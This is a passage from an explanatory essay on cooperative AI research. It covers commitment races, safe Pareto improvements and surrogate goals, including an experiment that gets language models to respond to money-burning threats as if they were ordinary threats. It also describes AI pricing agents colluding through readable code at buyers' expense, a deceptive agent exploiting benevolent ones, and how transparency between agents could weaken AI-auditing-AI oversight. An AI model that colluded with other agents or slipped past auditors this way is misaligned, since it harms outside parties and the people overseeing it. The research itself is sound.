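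Making each commitment lapse if it conflicts with another may not solve the problem, as the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AIs, explains in its 2026 research agenda. If one agent's demand lapses on conflict, its partner has a reason to make a demand that doesn't. In the desert game, the country with the firmer commitment would get 2 and the more reasonable one would get nothing. Clifton suggests that agents could instead agree in advance to take any clash to a further round of bargaining, and any clash there to another. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally argued with confidence that superintelligent AIs would escape the problem, but its author later found a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and now hopes only that the proposed solution would keep demands that conflict slightly from leading to disaster.

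*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* replies that gains in coercive skill may largely cancel out, as when two chess players both train, and that deterrence may restrain the most destructive threats, as it has with nuclear weapons. The calculation above casts doubt on the first claim, because both countries gain the same ability and both lose by it. Deterrence works only if each side sees the other's commitment in time. A more promising reply is that joint commitments, such as contracts, may favour cooperation more than one-sided ones, because two countries that sign the same contract can't end up with incompatible demands.

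The countries still have to agree on the contract's terms. They could toss a coin for the desert, which would give each an average payoff of 1. But if each expects the other to give way, each expects to get 2 without a contract. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) makes the same point about Chicken in general. Each country may also exaggerate its confidence to get better terms.

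### Bargaining as before, but with less to lose

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, however they would have bargained without it. The agents don't have to agree on what is fair or on who would have won.

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's full example, each country leaves the decision to a representative, who can make a demand or give way, with or without raising an army. Being unarmed against an armed opponent is so bad that both normally arm. But if both make demands unarmed, there is no war and each country gets 1. The countries therefore instruct their representatives to stay unarmed, but to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were worth −3, the payoff from war. The representatives face the same payoffs as before, so they should demand or give way as they would have when armed. Whenever they would have gone to war, each country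 now gets 1, and all other payoffs stay the same. If each representative makes a demand a quarter of the time, each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1.

The instructions must be public and binding, and each must apply only if the other country gives the same one. The representatives must also actually treat a harmless clash as a disaster. A country that secretly told its representative the clash was harmless could demand the desert every time. Against an honest representative that makes demands a quarter of the time, it would average 1.75 instead of 1. The remedy for dangerous commitments therefore depends on credible evidence of what an agent wants. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds that agents will take part only if they trust that the safety net won't lead others to demand more.

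The range of possible improvements is growing. In one of Sauerberg and Oesterheld's examples, the players play a harmless copy of Chicken, then carry out actions and payments that depend on its result. This reduces each player's loss in the worst outcome from 9 to 2, and in every other outcome at least one player gains and neither loses. In tests on randomly generated games, allowing such payments made safe improvements much more common. If players can also sell an outside party a contract whose value depends on the result, nearly every game has a safe improvement, except those in which one side's gain is always the other's loss.

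Agents may still disagree about which improvement to adopt. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives a partial solution for programs that read each other. In its example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its principal's favourite slot, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. This can happen even though the assistants can read each other's code, if each principal expected the other's assistant to give way.

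In their solution, each program works out what would happen if both stuck to their original plans. If the result is wasteful, each lists the alternatives it would accept, and they choose one on both lists. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a player never expects to lose by accepting alternatives up to a floor, as long as it is sure that others won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. The floor is the lowest payoff the player could get in any efficient outcome. For the meeting, the floor is 1 each, so the assistants can at least fall back on the third slot. In the desert game it is 0, which is what a country gets by giving way. Renegotiation therefore prevents the war but leaves the rest of the bargaining problem unsolved.

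### Giving threats a harmless target

A surrogate goal is a safe Pareto improvement that an agent might adopt by changing its own values. Baumann suggests in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* that an agent could come to care intensely about preventing the creation of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. A blackmailer could then threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill somebody. The agent might still pay, but if it refused, the result would be a harmless sphere.

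The new goal mustn't interfere with the agent's other aims, which is why the sphere should be something that almost never occurs otherwise. The goal also shouldn't change how attractive threats are. Making them more attractive would lead to more threats, and making them less attractive would give blackmailers a reason to punish agents that adopt the goal. Baumann notes in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the parties usually don't know exactly how attractive different threats are, which makes this hard to achieve.

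The blackmailer must also believe that the agent has the goal. Declaring it isn't enough, because an agent that only pretended to care about preventing platinum spheres could ignore every threat to make one. But an agent that really has the goal has a reason to hide it from anyone who might exploit it. Baumann therefore suggests announcing the goal before adopting it, or building it into an AI from the start.

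Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can behave as if they had a surrogate goal in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. They wrote 101 scenarios in which somebody threatens to spend money on harming the model's user, and a matching version of each in which the threat is just to burn the same amount of money. They wanted the model to give in equally often to both. Instructing the model to do this worked poorly. Training it on suitable examples worked much better, and so did a procedure with three separate prompts. The model first checks whether the text contains a threat to burn money, then translates any such threat into an ordinary one, and finally responds to a prompt that doesn't mention surrogate goals.

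The three-step procedure also had the fewest side effects. In situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for the trained models. The experiment used older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, so newer ones may do better. It tested only how the target responds, not whether a blackmailer would believe that the target had the goal and switch to the harmless threat.

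### Why a little more credibility can be worse than none

Perfect disclosure and commitment might prevent conflict, but Clifton argues that a small step towards them could make it worse. If commitments become somewhat more credible, agents may commit to threats more often, and the extra threats they carry out may outweigh the conflicts they avoid. Clifton cites only internal modelling at the Center on Long-Term Risk as support, so outsiders can't check which assumptions the result needs.

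A small example shows that it is at least possible. An agent threatens to harm a target unless the target hands over something worth 1. If the target refuses, the agent carries out the threat with probability *c*, which measures how credible the threat is. Carrying it out lowers the agent's payoff by 1, a vulnerable target's by 5 and a hardy target's by 1.25. Half the targets are of each kind, and the agent can't tell them apart. Vulnerable targets give in when *c* is above 20%, and hardy ones when it is above 80%.

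| Credibility of threat | Who would give in | Agent's average gain from threatening | Average value destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Nobody | −0.10, so it makes no threats | 0 |
| 30% | Vulnerable targets | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| 50% | Vulnerable targets | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 70% | Vulnerable targets | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| 90% | Everybody | 1.00 | 0 |

The destruction is greatest when threats are credible enough to be worth making but don't convince every target. It disappears at 90% only because every target gives in, which is efficient but still harms the targets.

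Better disclosure would help at the intermediate levels. If hardy targets could prove they were hardy, the agent would gain nothing by threatening them, so it would leave them alone. Vulnerable targets would still give in, but nobody would carry out a threat. In this example, the waste arises because commitment has improved faster than disclosure. Partial credibility can also help a lot where promises matter more than threats. In the running example, attestations can support cooperation even if most exploiters can forge them. Clifton's argument is a good reason to ask which abilities will improve first, but it doesn't show that gradual progress is harmful overall.

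### When the pair gains and others lose

Two agents sell the same digital product, which costs them nothing to supply. Each can charge 4 or 6. Eight buyers value the product at 10 and two value it at 5. Buyers choose the cheaper seller and split evenly if the prices are equal.

| | Each seller earns | All buyers gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge 4 | 20 | 50 | 90 |
| Both charge 6 | 24 | 32 | 80 |

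A seller that charges 4 while its rival charges 6 earns 40, and the rival earns nothing. The sellers are therefore in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and without credible commitments both charge 4. If each can show the other a program that charges 6 as long as the other's program does, both charge 6. Two exploiters use the same device to get 3 each in the running example. Here the sellers earn 8 more in total, but the buyers are 18 worse off, including two buyers who are priced out of the market.

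*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* cites research suggesting that pricing algorithms may make collusion more likely even when they don't communicate explicitly. It answers the general objection by arguing that harm to outsiders should shrink as more parties gain the ability to cooperate. The example partly supports this. If the buyers could also make binding agreements, they could pay the sellers slightly more than 8 to keep the price at 4. The sellers would earn a little over 48 and the buyers would keep nearly 42, so both groups would do better than under price-fixing. Including the buyers would prevent the waste, but they would still be worse off than if the sellers had never been able to collude, because they would have to pay the sellers to keep the price down.

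This is one reason researchers disagree about transparency between agents. Those who worry about wars and failed bargains want AIs that can show each other their values and commitments, while those who rely on AIs to check other AIs' work want designers to control how much the agents can learn about each other. Duclaux and colleagues draw the second lesson from their finding that agents cooperate more at higher transparency. The two aims mostly concern different pairs of agents. Two companies' negotiators may need to read each other's code, but an auditor and the agent it audits probably shouldn't be able to. All of these agents can still be open to the people responsible for them. Designers may not always be able to separate the cases, though, because negotiators for two sellers could use the same openness to fix prices.

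### Being known as a soft target

Proving good values can also attract exploiters. Suppose an agent in the running example can prove that it will cooperate with everyone. If 40% of potential partners are reciprocators and pairs form at random, its average payoff is 1.2. A known reciprocator, which defects against agents that can't prove they will cooperate, averages 1.8. The difference grows if exploiters can choose their partners, because they get 5 from the unconditional cooperator and at most 3 from a known reciprocator, so they will seek out the cooperator. If only exploiters reach it, its average falls to 0.

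In the experiment with apples and waste, messages similarly helped the deceptive agent and hurt the benevolent ones, which couldn't exclude it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns more generally that an agent that does well among partners with similar objectives may not cope with malicious ones, and that agents that keep interacting will find and exploit each other's weaknesses.

The remedy is to make good values known together with their limits. An agent that proves it will cooperate only with cooperators gives an exploiter a reason to commit to cooperating. According to the same report, punishing defectors is often critical to sustaining cooperation, but a vengeful character is a crude way to do it because vengeance can destroy more than it protects. Some facts, like the weak point in the country's defences, may still be too dangerous to disclose without an agreement on how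 the other side may use them.

### What decides whether credibility helps

Whether more credible signals lead to better outcomes depends largely on which commitment an agent would most like to make. The table compares two reciprocators that know each other's values, two exploiters, and the two countries in the desert game.

| Game | Attractive early commitment | If one side makes it visibly | If both make it unseen |
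|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt (two reciprocators) | Cooperate | 3 each | 3 each |
| Prisoner's Dilemma (two exploiters) | Cooperate if the other does | 3 each | 3 each, if the conditions fit together |
| Chicken (two countries) | Demand the desert | 2 for it, 0 for the other | −3 each |

A race to commit does little harm in the first two games, because an agent gains by committing to something its partner also wants. It can do more harm in Chicken, where an agent gains by committing to something its partner would like to prevent. Research on simulation has found similarly mixed results. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), Kovařík and colleagues found that agents able to simulate each other can come to cooperate when distrust is the only obstacle, but that simulation can also lower welfare by making new threats possible.

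Many real encounters combine these games. A buyer and a seller of computer time both want a trade, as in a stag hunt, but each would like to be the first to commit to a price, as in Chicken. A device that lets them trust each other to deliver can also let each lock in its price. Whether the device improves the outcome depends on whether they can see each other's commitments before their own become final, and on whether the deal harms anyone outside it.
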